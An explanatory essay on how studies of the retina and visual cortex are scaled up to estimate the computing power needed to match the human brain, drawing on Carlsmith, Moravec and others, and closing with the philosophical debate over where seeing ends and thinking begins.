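# Where vision ends and general intelligence begins, and what the answer does to estimates of AI compute

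## What does separating seeing from thinking have to do with AI compute?

Some researchers estimate how much computing power a human-level artificial intelligence would need by studying the human brain. The brain already performs the tasks in question, so a computer that could reproduce all of its work would be powerful enough. Nobody can measure the brain's computing power directly, so one approach starts with vision, which machines learned to imitate early. It treats the computing power used by a program that recognises pictures as a clue to how much the whole brain's work would require. Researchers then have to say how much of the brain's work the program does, so they need to draw a line between seeing and thinking.

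Joseph Carlsmith wrote *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation (now Coefficient Giving) that wanted to forecast when AI systems would match people at various tasks. Carlsmith could not say where classifying an object stops and thinking, feeling or predicting begins. An image classifier is a program that can label a picture "house", "dog" or "child". A person may look at the same pictures and recognise a "house I'd like to live in", a "dog that I love" or a "child in danger".

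The child is perhaps the hardest of the three cases. To recognise the danger, an onlooker has to notice the pond, know that small children cannot swim and anticipate the next few seconds, all of which sounds like thinking. Yet the onlooker may notice the danger as quickly as the colour of the child's coat. Carlsmith allows that all these categories might draw on the same simple visual features, which the brain detects early. If so, the early stages count as vision, and the difficulty is in classifying the later ones.

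Listing everything that people can recognise does not settle the matter either. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Kate Storrs, June 11, 2020* (2020), Storrs, a vision researcher, thought the number of visual categories more or less impossible to count. A person who has seen tens of thousands of chairs immediately recognises the next one as a chair, but also sees many properties that set it apart from other chairs. Vision provides a description that the person can then divide up to suit the situation. Storrs considered naming the main object in a picture a tiny portion of what the visual system does. On this view, the system mostly presents a three-dimensional world of objects with materials, positions and possible uses.

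The opposite pole is central intelligence: reasoning, planning, judgement and other abilities that draw on any sense or on none. People can do sums or plan a journey with their eyes shut. Some clinical cases separate the two quite cleanly. *How cortical neurons help us see* (Blumberg and Kreiman, 2010) describes patients who cannot tell hues apart after brain damage but can still say what colour bananas are. "Dog that I love" does not fit neatly at either pole, and philosophers have proposed several criteria for deciding cases like it.

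### Compute, running and training

Compute means either an amount of computation or computing power, which is how fast a machine computes. The amount is usually measured in FLOP, short for "floating point operations". Each operation is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a format like scientific notation. Speed is measured in FLOP/s, the number of these operations per second. The V100, a processor that cost about $10,000 in 2020, could reach roughly 10¹⁴ (a hundred trillion) FLOP/s.

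A computer also has to store information and move it quickly to wherever the arithmetic happens. Carlsmith assumes adequate memory and communication, so we can't tell from a brain-based figure in FLOP/s which actual machine would be sufficient.

Running compute is the computation a finished system uses to perform a task. It is easy to confuse with training compute, the total computation used to produce the system by machine learning, in which a program adjusts its internal numbers over a great many examples. Training compute can be far larger. In Carlsmith's example, the image classifier ResNet-152 uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to label one picture and took about 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, a billion times as much.

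Estimates based on the brain's activity per second are estimates of running compute, and converting them into training compute is risky. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes (2023) compared the ratio of training to running compute in brains with the ratio extrapolated from the language models of the time. The brain's ratio came out about ten million times lower, and Byrnes had no good explanation for the difference.

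"Matching" the brain also has a narrow meaning in this literature. Carlsmith treats a task as a relation between inputs and outputs, such as reading the description of a software problem and producing working code within an hour. This excludes consciousness and other properties that go beyond inputs and outputs. The love in "dog that I love" therefore matters only to the extent that it changes what a person says or does.

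### From the eye to the inferior temporal cortex

Vision begins in the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, where roughly 100 million photoreceptors respond to light. Circuits in the retina condense their signals, and about a million cells carry the result out along the optic nerve. Blumberg and Kreiman trace the route from there, relying mostly on anatomical work in macaque monkeys, since researchers can seldom use invasive methods on people. The fibres lead to the lateral geniculate nucleus, part of the thalamus deep in the brain. Cells there project to V1, the primary visual cortex, at the back of the head. V1 is where signals from the two eyes first come together. It is also the first area of the visual cortex, the part of the brain's outer layer that mainly processes signals from the eyes.

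Two main pathways lead onward from V1. The dorsal stream deals mainly with motion, position and depth. The ventral stream runs through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex, towards the lower side of the brain, and supports object recognition. Cells further along the ventral stream respond to larger and more complicated things. According to *Hierarchical feature binding in a spiking neural network model*, V1 cells prefer edges at a particular angle, V4 cells respond to the curve of an object's outline, and cells in the inferior temporal cortex respond to complex shapes. The whole sequence is fast enough for people to recognise and categorise an object in about 150 milliseconds.

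High-level vision refers to the late stages of visual processing, which represent objects, faces, scenes and events instead of edges and colours. In these areas, nearly everyone has one patch that responds most strongly to faces, another to places and another to written words, according to *Individual variation in the functional lateralization of human ventral temporal cortex*. The patch for words makes the label "visual" seem a little loose, because people must learn to read before they can respond to a written word as a word.

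From the last purely visual stages, signals pass to areas that also serve other purposes. Blumberg and Kreiman single out the prefrontal cortex, which probably helps to interpret what one sees in light of the task at hand, and the hippocampus and its surroundings, which help to form long-term memories. The end of the purely visual stages is a less natural place to draw the line between seeing and thinking than it would be if signals travelled only forwards. Connections run backwards at every stage after the retina, so the inferior temporal cortex sends signals to V4, V4 to V2, and so on. Other connections skip stages.

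*Concurrent category-selective neural activity across the ventral occipito-temporal cortex* describes the hierarchical organisation of object recognition as disputed beyond the earliest stages. Some recognition can also happen before the last stage. Quaia and Krauzlis (2024), in *Object recognition in primates*, tested whether a computer model of V1 cells alone could tell faces from non-faces, a task that matters when something appears at the edge of the visual field, before the eyes turn to it. The model's performance exceeded 80% in realistic conditions, while a model of the lateral geniculate nucleus did considerably worse. Quaia and Krauzlis still think that fine discriminations probably depend on the inferior temporal cortex. But an estimate that assigns recognition to one area and edges to another oversimplifies how the brain divides the work.

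### Three ways the line enters an estimate

The most direct way to use vision in estimating the brain's compute is to scale up from it, by what Carlsmith calls the functional method. This method takes the compute used to run an artificial system that does some job the brain also does, and scales it up according to the portion of the brain that does that job. If the job occupies a tenth of the brain, the whole brain should need about ten times as much compute as the system, and if it occupies a thousandth, about a thousand times as much. A modest disagreement about a small portion can therefore change the total a lot.

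The retina is a separate piece of tissue, so an estimate that starts there has at least a clear physical boundary. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, scaled up from it by the brain's size. The visual cortex has no such clear boundary. If we assume that an image classifier does everything the visual cortex does, then the classifier's low compute use implies that the whole brain needs little compute too. But if much of the same tissue is used to judge whether one can grasp a bottle or whether a child is about to fall, the classifier has matched only a small part of the region's work, and the estimate for the whole brain rises. The estimate must be adjusted further if the classifier is worse than people even at labelling.

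An informal forum post, *Estimating Brain-Equivalent Compute from Image Recognition Algorithms*, shows how deciding where vision ends can affect such a calculation. Its author compared an image-recognition network with V1 and left out areas V2 to V5, partly to exclude cognitive processes that the network certainly did not cover. This choice raises the final figure, because the same network is matched to a smaller part of the brain. After collecting most of the data, the author noticed how much else the visual cortex does, such as assembling a steady picture from successive eye movements and following change over time, and conceded that no algorithm yet covered the region.

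Carlsmith has a more basic worry about assigning portions in this way. He asks what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates, and doubts that it makes sense even to say the fraction is more than a millionth. He suspects that comparisons between image classifiers and the visual cortex could have the same problem.

Subtraction instead starts with a total for the whole brain, perhaps from a count of its neurons and connections, and removes whatever a given AI system would not need. A system that only reads text and proves theorems might do without vision. The closest published discussions concern functions other than vision. Byrnes guesses that dropping irrelevant processing, such as smell, would reduce the estimate by a factor of about two. Carlsmith considers the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that holds some 80% of the brain's neurons. A very few people lack one,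 in some reported cases with only mild effects on their intelligence. He declines to cut the estimate by 80%, because the cerebellum makes up only about 10% of the brain's mass and because some tasks that an estimate should cover, such as neurosurgery or calligraphy, may well depend on it. He also expects that leaving out dispensable parts would reduce the estimate by less than a factor of ten.

Removing vision leaves half the total compute if vision takes up half the brain, and four fifths if it takes up a fifth. These results differ by a factor of 1.6, which is negligible compared with the other uncertainties in this field. The exact share would matter much only if vision accounted for nearly all of the brain. However, where we draw the line between seeing and thinking does change what the remaining system could do. If recognising "child in danger" counts as seeing, removing vision also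 removes some judgement.

An estimate can also assume that the brain tissue used for thinking takes as much compute to imitate as the tissue used for vision. Konrad Kording, a neuroscientist at the University of Pennsylvania, suggested this possibility in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Konrad Kording, September 11, 2019* (2019). He put vision at roughly half of the brain's hardware and observed that computers could already solve much of the vision problem with very modest compute, so the other half might not be especially difficult either. He offered this as a low-end estimate and raised objections to it himself. Nobody in 2019 knew how to automate high-level decision-making, and vision might have been the easy half. In support of the estimate, people once took chess and the multiplication of large numbers for strong signs of intelligence, and both turned out to need little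 computation. It was also possible that the brain used more of its resources for learning, by constantly updating itself, than for seeing or deciding.

Anyone who scales up from vision by volume or neuron count makes this assumption, because the multiplication assigns the same amount of compute to every cubic centimetre or every neuron. How bold the assumption is depends on where vision is taken to end. A program that detects edges is weak evidence about how much compute judgement takes, while one that could pick out the child in danger would be much better evidence, since it would already do some of the work that might count as thinking. Kording himself did not think vision had a definite extent, and called it "not an easily definable space". What counts as solving it depends on what the rest of the brain needs to know.

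### Enough hardware, and the least that would do

None of these estimates shows that anyone can build the system in question, because a computer also needs the right software, which here includes trained models. The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, for example, has only 302 neurons, and researchers have had a map of their connections since 1986. Yet as of 2020 nobody had produced a simulation that behaved like the worm across a wide range of situations, and a shortage of FLOP/s did not seem to be the main obstacle. Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain, provided one has the right software.

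A compute budget that is enough for a task may also be far larger than necessary. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, explains this with an analogy. Someone wants to know whether they have enough bricks to build a bridge over a river, and there is only one existing bridge to study. They can count its bricks or, if it is made of steel, try to work out how many bricks would do the same job. Either way, they may conclude that 100,000 bricks are enough without knowing the smallest number that would hold. Asking how many bricks are "equivalent" to a steel bridge does not help, because the question has no clear meaning until one says what the bricks are supposed to achieve. Carlsmith says the brain is likewise only one example of a system that performs these tasks.

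The surplus can be very large. A person who multiplies two long numbers in their head uses a great deal of neural activity to do what a computer does in one FLOP. Counting parts can mislead just as badly. Someone who did not understand the V100 processor might count one operation per transistor per clock tick and arrive at about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, some 200,000 times what the chip can deliver. But the computer scientist Paul Christiano told Carlsmith that he expected at least some tasks to use most of the brain's resources and to be performed by the brain at close to maximum efficiency. For those tasks, a sufficient budget would be close to the minimum. Carlsmith did not investigate the claim.

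An estimate scaled up from vision is less well supported than the count of bricks. The image classifier it is based on probably uses more compute than its job requires, which would make the estimate too high. The estimate would be too low if the rest of the brain takes more compute to imitate, piece for piece, than the part that sees.

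## How is a whole-brain compute figure derived from models of vision?

To scale up from vision, one needs to know how much compute some piece of visual work takes and a ratio between that piece and the whole brain. Hans Moravec, a roboticist who had written vision programs, took both from the retina. *Brains, Eyes and Computers* (Moravec, 1998) gives the whole calculation in a few lines.

About a million fibres leave the retina. Each one carries signals from a small patch of the image and indicates a difference in light, either across space or over time, so Moravec counts a million detections of edges and motion. Robot vision programs of the time needed about 100 computer instructions for one such detection, which comes to 100 million instructions per image. The retina seems to process about ten images a second. Matching it therefore takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (million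 instructions per second). The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, and the last step multiplies by that:

10⁶ detections × 100 instructions × 10 per second × 10⁵ = 10¹⁴ instructions per second

This is 100 million MIPS. If one instruction counts as one FLOP, it is roughly the top speed of a single V100 processor.

Moravec's whole-brain figure works out to only 1,000 instructions per second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons. He conceded that this is probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can produce 1,000 finely timed pulses per second. His estimate assumes very efficient programs that do the job of a group of about a thousand neurons without simulating each neuron.

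Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, also sought support for his estimate in a comparison with Deep Blue, the machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue ran at the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain, and Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. But nobody had measured that efficiency, and a brain estimate ten times higher would have implied one three-hundredth, which sounds about as plausible. The comparison therefore does little to confirm his figure.

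Moravec also checked the figure against the brain's memory. If each of its 100 trillion synapses (the connections between neurons) stores one byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes. Computers had long carried about one megabyte per MIPS, so that much memory would correspond to 100 million MIPS. But Moravec attributes this ratio to people building computers to work at a human pace, and the ratio is very different in video processors and data archives.

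The same article forecast that cheap machines would reach this speed in the 2020s. According to Grace (2015), by 2009 Moravec expected this to take another 20 or 30 years, apparently because computer prices were no longer falling as quickly. The revision did not change his calculation about the retina.

### Networks that predict the retina's signals

Besides detecting edges and motion, the retina can, according to Carlsmith, anticipate motion, signal that an expected stimulus has failed to appear, adapt to different lighting, and suppress vision while the eyes jump from one point to another. Researchers may not have found all of its abilities.

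One way around the problem is to train a neural network to predict whatever the retina sends out. The network receives an image and predicts the pulses, or spikes, of the ganglion cells, whose fibres make up the optic nerve. Carlsmith worked out the compute for two such models.

Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019) trained a three-layer network to predict the responses of salamander ganglion cells. Its predictions had a correlation above 0.7 with the real responses, where the cells' own reliability limits the maximum to about 0.8. Predicting one cell for one second takes about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP. The first layer uses most of that, and many cells can share it, so predicting 2,500 cells would take only slightly more compute in total, or about 10⁷ FLOP/s per cell. A million cells at that rate need 10¹³ FLOP/s. But the number of cells that share a network is a judgement, and Carlsmith was unsure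 about it. A typical experiment involves 5 to 15 cells, and sharing the network among so few would make the compute per cell about 200 times higher.

Batty and colleagues (2017) used primate cells, which are a better guide to human cells, and their network captured about 80% of the explainable variation. The network needs around 10⁵ FLOP for every 0.83 milliseconds, or about 10⁸ FLOP/s. Carlsmith counted the whole network's compute for each cell because he had no better idea of how it scales. This gave him 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for the retina.

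Moravec's figure for the retina was 10⁹, which is lower by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000. Some of this gap is probably due to a difference in the task. Moravec estimated the compute needed to produce a useful result, detecting edges and motion, while these networks have to reproduce the retina's spikes.

It is unclear how faithfully a model has to do that. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Stephen Baccus* (2020) summarizes the views of a Stanford neurobiologist whose group developed the salamander model. Baccus expected his field to accept a model that matched each cell as well as the cell matches itself on repeated trials, provided it also captured the correlations between cells. He was less happy with correlation as a measure of what matters, and pointed out that a model could miss a tiger hiding in the bushes and lose very little of its score.

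The networks may also use far more compute than the task requires. The salamander model spends 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s on a black-and-white image of 50 by 50 pixels. EfficientNet-B2, an image classifier designed to use little compute, can label ten colour pictures a second with half as much compute, presumably detecting many edges in the process, although each picture contains about 60 times as many input values. But neither retina model adapts to changing light, and researchers have tested both on only a narrow class of images, so a full replica could need more compute.

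### What to multiply by

Moravec's factor of 100,000 is disputable even as a measurement of how much larger the brain is than the retina. He describes the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, which implies a volume of at most 0.05 cubic centimetres and a brain at least 30,000 times as large. Carlsmith cites other dimensions that put the retina's volume at 0.4 cubic centimetres, which lowers the ratio to about 4,000.

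Anders Sandberg, who has also estimated the brain's computing needs, objected to using volume. In a 1998 exchange with Moravec, he argued that the brain and retina can't be compared by volume because of differences in "tissue structure and constraints", and he preferred to count neurons. The brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, depending on whether one includes the photoreceptors, so his method would cut Moravec's total by a factor of 10 to 100. Moravec replied that the retina's neurons are unusually small and tightly packed. He argued that two small neurons can evolve in place of a larger one without using more energy or materials, in which case counting neurons would be misleading.

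Carlsmith did not settle the dispute. He worked out the result for each basis, in operations per second:

| Basis for scaling | Brain compared with retina | Starting from Moravec (10⁹) | Starting from the salamander network (10¹³) | Starting from the primate network (10¹⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass or volume | 4 × 10³ to 10⁵ | 4 × 10¹² to 10¹⁴ | 4 × 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ | 4 × 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ |
| Neurons | 10³ to 10⁴ | 10¹² to 10¹³ | 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ | 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ |
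| Synapses | 10⁵ to 10⁶ | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ | 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰ |
| Energy use | 4 × 10³ | 4 × 10¹² | 4 × 10¹⁶ | 4 × 10¹⁷ |

The neural networks thus raise the whole-brain figure from between 10¹² and 10¹⁵ to between 10¹⁶ and 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

Every row still treats the brain as a scaled-up retina. But retinal circuits probably change less with experience than the rest of the brain, carry signals almost entirely in one direction, and have to fit into a thin sheet that light can get through. It is hard to say whether these differences make the totals too high or too low. Moravec thought evolution had probably packed more computation into the retina than into average brain tissue because vision is so important to survival, which would make the totals too high. Several retina specialists told Carlsmith they were fairly sympathetic to scaling up from the retina, but he singled out its low plasticity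 as a reason the totals might be too low.

### A formula for the visual cortex

The visual cortex is a more representative sample of the brain than the retina, since the cortex as a whole makes up about 80% of the brain's mass. Carlsmith's procedure for the visual cortex comes down to one line:

whole-brain FLOP/s = model FLOP/s × g / (v × s)

Multiplying the model's compute by the gap factor g, which is how many times as much compute it would need to fully match people at its task, gives the compute for a human-level version. Dividing that by the task share s, the fraction of the visual region's capacity that goes to this task, gives the compute for everything the region does. Dividing again by the visual fraction v, the region's share of the brain, gives the figure for the whole brain.

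Carlsmith's model is EfficientNet-B2. It spends about 10⁹ FLOP on a picture, and on a standard test with 1,000 categories the right label is among its five best guesses about 95% of the time, roughly as often as for a person. People can recognise about ten images a second, so Carlsmith runs the classifier at that rate, which takes 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. For v he uses 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons, a ballpark figure, because he found no good count for the human visual cortex as a whole. He then tries three combinations of s and g:

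| Estimate | Task share (s) | Share of the whole brain (v × s) | Gap factor (g) | Whole-brain FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 0.1% to 1% | 10 | 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ |
| Middle | 1% | 0.01% to 0.1% | 100 | 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ |
| High | 0.3% | 0.003% to 0.03% | 1,000 | 3 × 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |

In the low row, a human-level classifier requires 10¹⁰ × 10 = 10¹¹ FLOP/s. If it does the work of 1% of the brain, the whole brain needs 10¹³ FLOP/s, and if it does the work of 0.1%, the whole brain needs 10¹⁴. The middle row's figures are 10¹² divided by 0.001 and by 0.0001, and the high row's are 10¹³ divided by 0.0003 and by 0.00003. The high row's task share of 0.3% represents 1% of V1, which Carlsmith takes to hold about three tenths of the visual cortex's neurons.

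The tenfold spread within each row comes entirely from v. The result rises about 3,000-fold from the low row to the high row, all because of s and g, the two inputs Carlsmith calls "very made-up". His gap factors of 10 and 100 have some basis. The optic nerve has several times more fibres than the classifier has input values, and a larger classifier that performs better on unfamiliar photographs takes about 100 times as much compute to run. To get from 100 to 1,000, he multiplied by another factor of ten that he says he more or less made up.

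The task share is harder to estimate, because no part of the visual cortex is devoted solely to classifying images. Carlsmith suggests that the share of spikes, or of energy used for signalling, caused by the task might serve as a rough guide. He seems to mean something like what the technology researcher Eric Drexler calls "immediate neural activity", an informal measure of the brain activity that could be contributing to a task at a given moment.

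The answer also depends on the starting model. EfficientDet-D7, which finds and identifies several objects in one picture, uses about 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP per image, 300 times as much as EfficientNet-B2. Substituting it in the middle row, with everything else fixed, gives 3 × 10¹⁷ to 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. However, s should also rise, by an unknown amount, because finding and naming objects is a larger part of what the visual cortex does than naming them alone.

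### Speech, translation and a larger image model

The same formula applies outside vision, with v × s standing for the share of the brain that the task uses. Carlsmith reports, but did not check, two estimates that Drexler made in 2019. Baidu's speech-recognition system, DeepSpeech2, needs about 10⁹ FLOP/s to transcribe speech as someone talks. Drexler assumed that transcription uses more than 0.1% of the brain, which puts the whole brain at no more than about 10¹² FLOP/s. Google's translation system needs about 10¹¹ FLOP/s to translate one sentence per second. Drexler assumed that translation uses 1% of the brain, which puts the whole brain at about 10¹³ FLOP/s.

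These figures fall at or below the bottom of Carlsmith's range because Drexler made no allowance for a gap between machine and human performance. He used the same shares of the brain as Carlsmith's low row, but judged both systems to be near human quality. Applying Carlsmith's middle gap factor of 100 raises the two results to 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵. The shares are no easier to defend here than they are for vision. People often use the meaning of a sentence to make out an indistinct word, and anyone who counts that as part of transcription should assign transcription a larger share of the brain, which would lower the total again.

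The forum post *Estimating Brain-Equivalent Compute from Image Recognition Algorithms* starts from a much more expensive image classifier, CoAtNet-7, which uses 2.6 × 10¹² FLOP per picture. Its author matched this network to V1, with 280 million of the brain's 86 billion neurons. The brain therefore has 307 times as many neurons as V1, and at ten pictures a second:

307 × 2.6 × 10¹² × 10 ≈ 8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s

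The post also gives a training figure of 5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, but an arithmetic error makes it about half what it should be. CoAtNet-7 took 2 × 10²³ FLOP to train, so training a brain's worth of such networks would take 307 times that, about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Dividing this by the post's 18 years of childhood, or 5.7 × 10⁸ seconds, gives about 1.1 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. A computer would have to run at this speed continuously for 18 years to complete the training, so the figure is not comparable with those for running compute.

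Choosing V1 sets v at about 0.3%, and dividing by such a small number raises the total. If the same network represented the whole visual cortex, which Carlsmith puts at 1% to 10% of the brain, the running figure would be 3 to 30 times lower, between 2.6 × 10¹⁴ and 2.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The author chose V1 to be conservative, which here means erring towards too much compute. Dario Amodei, who advised Open Philanthropy, similarly recommended V1 to Carlsmith because classifiers plausibly also do some of the work of later visual areas.

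The post also lowers the total, however, by treating classification as V1's entire job, which sets s to 1. If only 1% of V1's capacity went to classification, as in Carlsmith's high row, the total would be 8 × 10¹⁷.

The choice of classifier matters more than either of these. If EfficientNet-B2 were run at ten pictures a second and matched to V1 in the same way, the estimate for the brain would be 3 × 10¹², about 2,600 times lower than with CoAtNet-7. In principle, the gap factor g should correct for this difference, because a network that uses less compute and performs worse is further from human performance. The post has no gap factor, so the full difference carries over into its estimate.

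Its author did notice that the eye has 120 million rods (the photoreceptors for dim light), while CoAtNet-7 receives about a quarter of a million pixels. Scaling compute with the number of inputs would suggest a gap factor of nearly 500 if each rod counted as an input. But the retina condenses the signal to about a million fibres before it reaches V1, and counting fibres instead of rods gives a factor of only about 4.

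### The wheelbarrow and the horse

Improving all these inputs would not resolve Carlsmith's doubt that a vision model automates any particular fraction of the visual cortex, which he compares to a wheelbarrow automating some fraction of a horse's legs. There may be no meaningful fraction to estimate, which is a different problem from the fraction being very small.

A classifier and a person can both label a photograph of a dog, but the person's visual cortex may use the same neurons to judge how far away the dog is and which way it is about to run. Similarly, a wheelbarrow and a horse can both move a load of bricks across a yard, so we can fairly compare the resources each uses for that task. We can't use that comparison to divide the horse's legs into a part that moves bricks and a part that climbs, kicks and jumps, because the same muscles do all of it. Nor would adding more wheelbarrows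 reproduce the legs' other abilities.

If that picture is right, better measurements would not reveal a value for s, and the same problem affects the bounds on it. One per cent of V1 is a cautious minimum only if the classifier corresponds to some percentage of V1. Carlsmith therefore warns against relying on such bounds, even when they appear conservative.

Networks trained to classify images are among the best available predictors of how neurons in the visual cortex respond to pictures. This partly answers the objection, since the wheelbarrow offers no comparable match. Carlsmith argues that if a task share makes sense at all, it should be large enough to explain why researchers can detect the resemblance with tools as coarse as brain scans. Kording cautioned him that a trivial observation can account for half the variation in the activity of a computer's transistors, so predicting activity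 falls some way short of understanding it.

One advantage of vision over many tasks as a basis for comparison is that brains evolved to spot predators and food, so they are more likely to recognise objects efficiently. They did not evolve to play board games, so the effort a brain puts into chess or noughts and crosses is a poor guide to the FLOP/s a machine needs to play them. This also counts against Moravec's use of Deep Blue, a chess computer.

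### Why Carlsmith gave the method some weight

Carlsmith relied mainly on the mechanistic method, which doesn't require deciding where vision ends. It starts from the brain's 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses. On the estimates he finds most plausible, an average neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes arrive at synapses each second. The simplest models use one FLOP to register each spike's effect on the receiving neuron. Carlsmith allows up to 100 to cover more complicated synapses and some forms of learning, which gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Computing when each of the brain's 10¹¹ neurons fires, at 100 to a million FLOP/s per neuron, gives the same range.

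This range is also uncertain at both ends. If a model had to update every synapse each millisecond, instead of only when a spike arrives, it would need at least 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Grace notes that in 2008 Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated that emulating the brain as a network of spiking neurons would take 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. The figure could also be lower, because the brain often seems to use many unreliable neurons to represent one quantity, and a computer might replace them with a few numbers. Carlsmith found the arguments for lower figures more convincing than those for higher ones.

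The visual-cortex estimates run from 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, almost the same as the mechanistic range, though they use no information about synapses or firing rates. Two of their inputs are invented, so the match alone means little. Carlsmith learns more by running the calculation backwards. If the brain needed much more than 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, EfficientNet-B2, labelling ten pictures a second, would be using only about a thousandth of the compute needed to do the work of 1% of V1. He finds that fraction low enough to count as weak evidence that the mechanistic range is not much too low. He gives even less weight to the retina networks, which point to higher figures.

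How persuasive this is depends most on g, because a task share of 1% of V1 already looks small. A classifier that generalised to new scenes as well as people do, and was as hard to fool, might take 10,000 times as much compute to run as EfficientNet-B2. The high row would then be 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Carlsmith says explicitly that his factor of 1,000 is not an upper limit.

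## Is there a principled difference between seeing and thinking?

Carlsmith's formula requires a value for v, the share of the brain that counts as visual, and we can't get one by counting neurons until we decide what counts as vision. Philosophers and psychologists have argued about that question for its own sake. They usually describe a border between perception, which includes seeing, hearing and touching, and cognition, which includes thinking, reasoning and deciding. Many want to know whether the border is a "joint in nature", a division that exists in the mind whether or not anyone finds it useful.

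Some obvious ways of separating seeing from thinking do not work well. *Border Disputes* (Clarke and Beck, 2023), a survey of the debate, considers vividness, which the philosopher David Hume used to separate impressions from ideas. Seeing is usually more vivid than imagining, but people sometimes confuse the two. Voluntary control also fails as a test. People can choose to imagine a green traffic light and cannot choose to see a red one as green, but they cannot choose what to believe either. Someone offered $100 to believe that they are standing on a desk could not do it just by deciding to. They would have to climb onto the desk first.

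The most debated proposals for separating seeing from thinking concern what information vision can use, what kind of representation it produces, and whether it needs something in front of the eyes.

### Encapsulation

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because one ends in arrowheads and the other in fins that open outwards. They still look unequal to someone who has measured them and believes they are equal. In 1983 the philosopher Jerry Fodor drew on such cases to argue that vision and the other senses are input systems, each of which works from its own limited stock of information. An input system is encapsulated, meaning that it can't use information held elsewhere in the mind, such as the person's beliefs. Central systems, which determine what the person believes and does, can draw on anything the person knows. For Fodor, seeing therefore ends where processing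 gains access to the person's beliefs in general.

Fodor called the encapsulated systems modules. *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking* (Block, 2023) lists the other features Fodor expected modules to have: they are fast and automatic, handle one kind of input, have a fixed place in the brain's wiring, develop at a characteristic pace, and have inner workings that are largely inaccessible to the rest of the mind. Encapsulation would help explain the speed. *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking, by Ned Block* (Mandelbaum, 2024) gives the example of detecting snakes. A person who had to go through everything they knew about gardens before seeing a snake would react too late, so it is better to see quickly and occasionally mistake a hose for a snake.

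Müller (2005), in *There must be encapsulated nonconceptual content in vision*, defends Fodor in a different way. People experience objects, so whatever makes that experience possible must exist. Müller proposes that one requirement is a visual module that identifies objects from raw sensation. This argument depends on the claim that only an encapsulated system could do this. Psychologists have looked for more direct evidence by testing whether people's beliefs change what they see.

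### Do beliefs change what people see?

A top-down effect is an influence of beliefs, goals or expectations on perceptual processing. Firestone and Scholl's *Cognition does not affect perception* (2016) counted more than 175 papers published since 1995 that reported such effects. According to these papers, hills look steeper to people wearing heavy backpacks, desirable objects look closer than undesirable ones, and ambiguous surfaces look more transparent to people made thirsty by eating salty pretzels. If these papers are right, vision is not encapsulated, and the line Fodor drew between seeing and thinking does not exist.

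Psychologists had made similar claims before. In 1947 Bruner and Goodman reported that children saw coins as larger than cardboard discs of the same size, and that poor children saw the coins as larger than rich children did. Later researchers could reproduce the effect only when people judged the sizes from memory, and by the 1970s the movement that grew out of the study had lost most of its credibility. Firestone and Scholl think the newer work has similar weaknesses, and argue that none of it gives good evidence that thinking changes seeing.

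They do not deny that shutting one's eyes changes what one sees, but it does so only by changing the input. Connections that run backwards through the brain's visual areas do not settle the matter, because most areas have several functions and it is rarely clear which of them a returning signal affects. The assumptions built into vision do not settle it either, since many illusions of brightness depend on such assumptions and persist when the viewer knows better.

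Firestone and Scholl trace the reported effects to six recurring errors. Researchers looked only for results that would confirm their hypothesis, or mistook a change in judgement for a change in perception. Subjects guessed the purpose of the experiment and answered accordingly. In some studies the pictures differed in simple features such as brightness, and in others the effect came from a shift of attention or memory.

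One of their experiments tested a report that thinking about unethical actions makes the world look darker. In the original study, people thought about ethical or unethical actions and then rated the brightness of the room on a numerical scale. Those who had thought about unethical actions gave lower ratings. Firestone and Scholl repeated the study but replaced the numbers with patches of grey, from which each person picked one to match the room. If unethical thoughts darkened a person's vision, they would darken the patches as well as the room, so the two changes would cancel out and both groups would pick the same patch. But the people who had thought about unethical actions still picked a darker one, so the effect could not have come from how the room looked to them.

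Astigmatism can't explain the elongated figures in El Greco's paintings, as some people once supposed, because it would have stretched his view of the canvas as well as his view of the world, and the figures would have come out with normal proportions. Firestone and Scholl applied the same reasoning to a report that holding a wide rod makes a doorway-like gap look narrower. They had subjects use a second gap to show how wide the first one looked. If the rod made both gaps look narrower, the distortions should have cancelled out, but subjects still gave narrower estimates. Further experiments traced the effect to the demands of the task.

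This test works only if the supposed distortion affects the object and the measure equally. Knowing that bananas are yellow might make a grey picture of a banana look slightly yellow without changing how a plain grey patch looks, so the distortion would not cancel out. Clarke and Beck cite experimental reports of this effect, and of an orange heart looking redder than it was, but researchers still dispute the results. Even Block, who accepts many top-down effects, thinks this one is probably not a case of thought changing perception.

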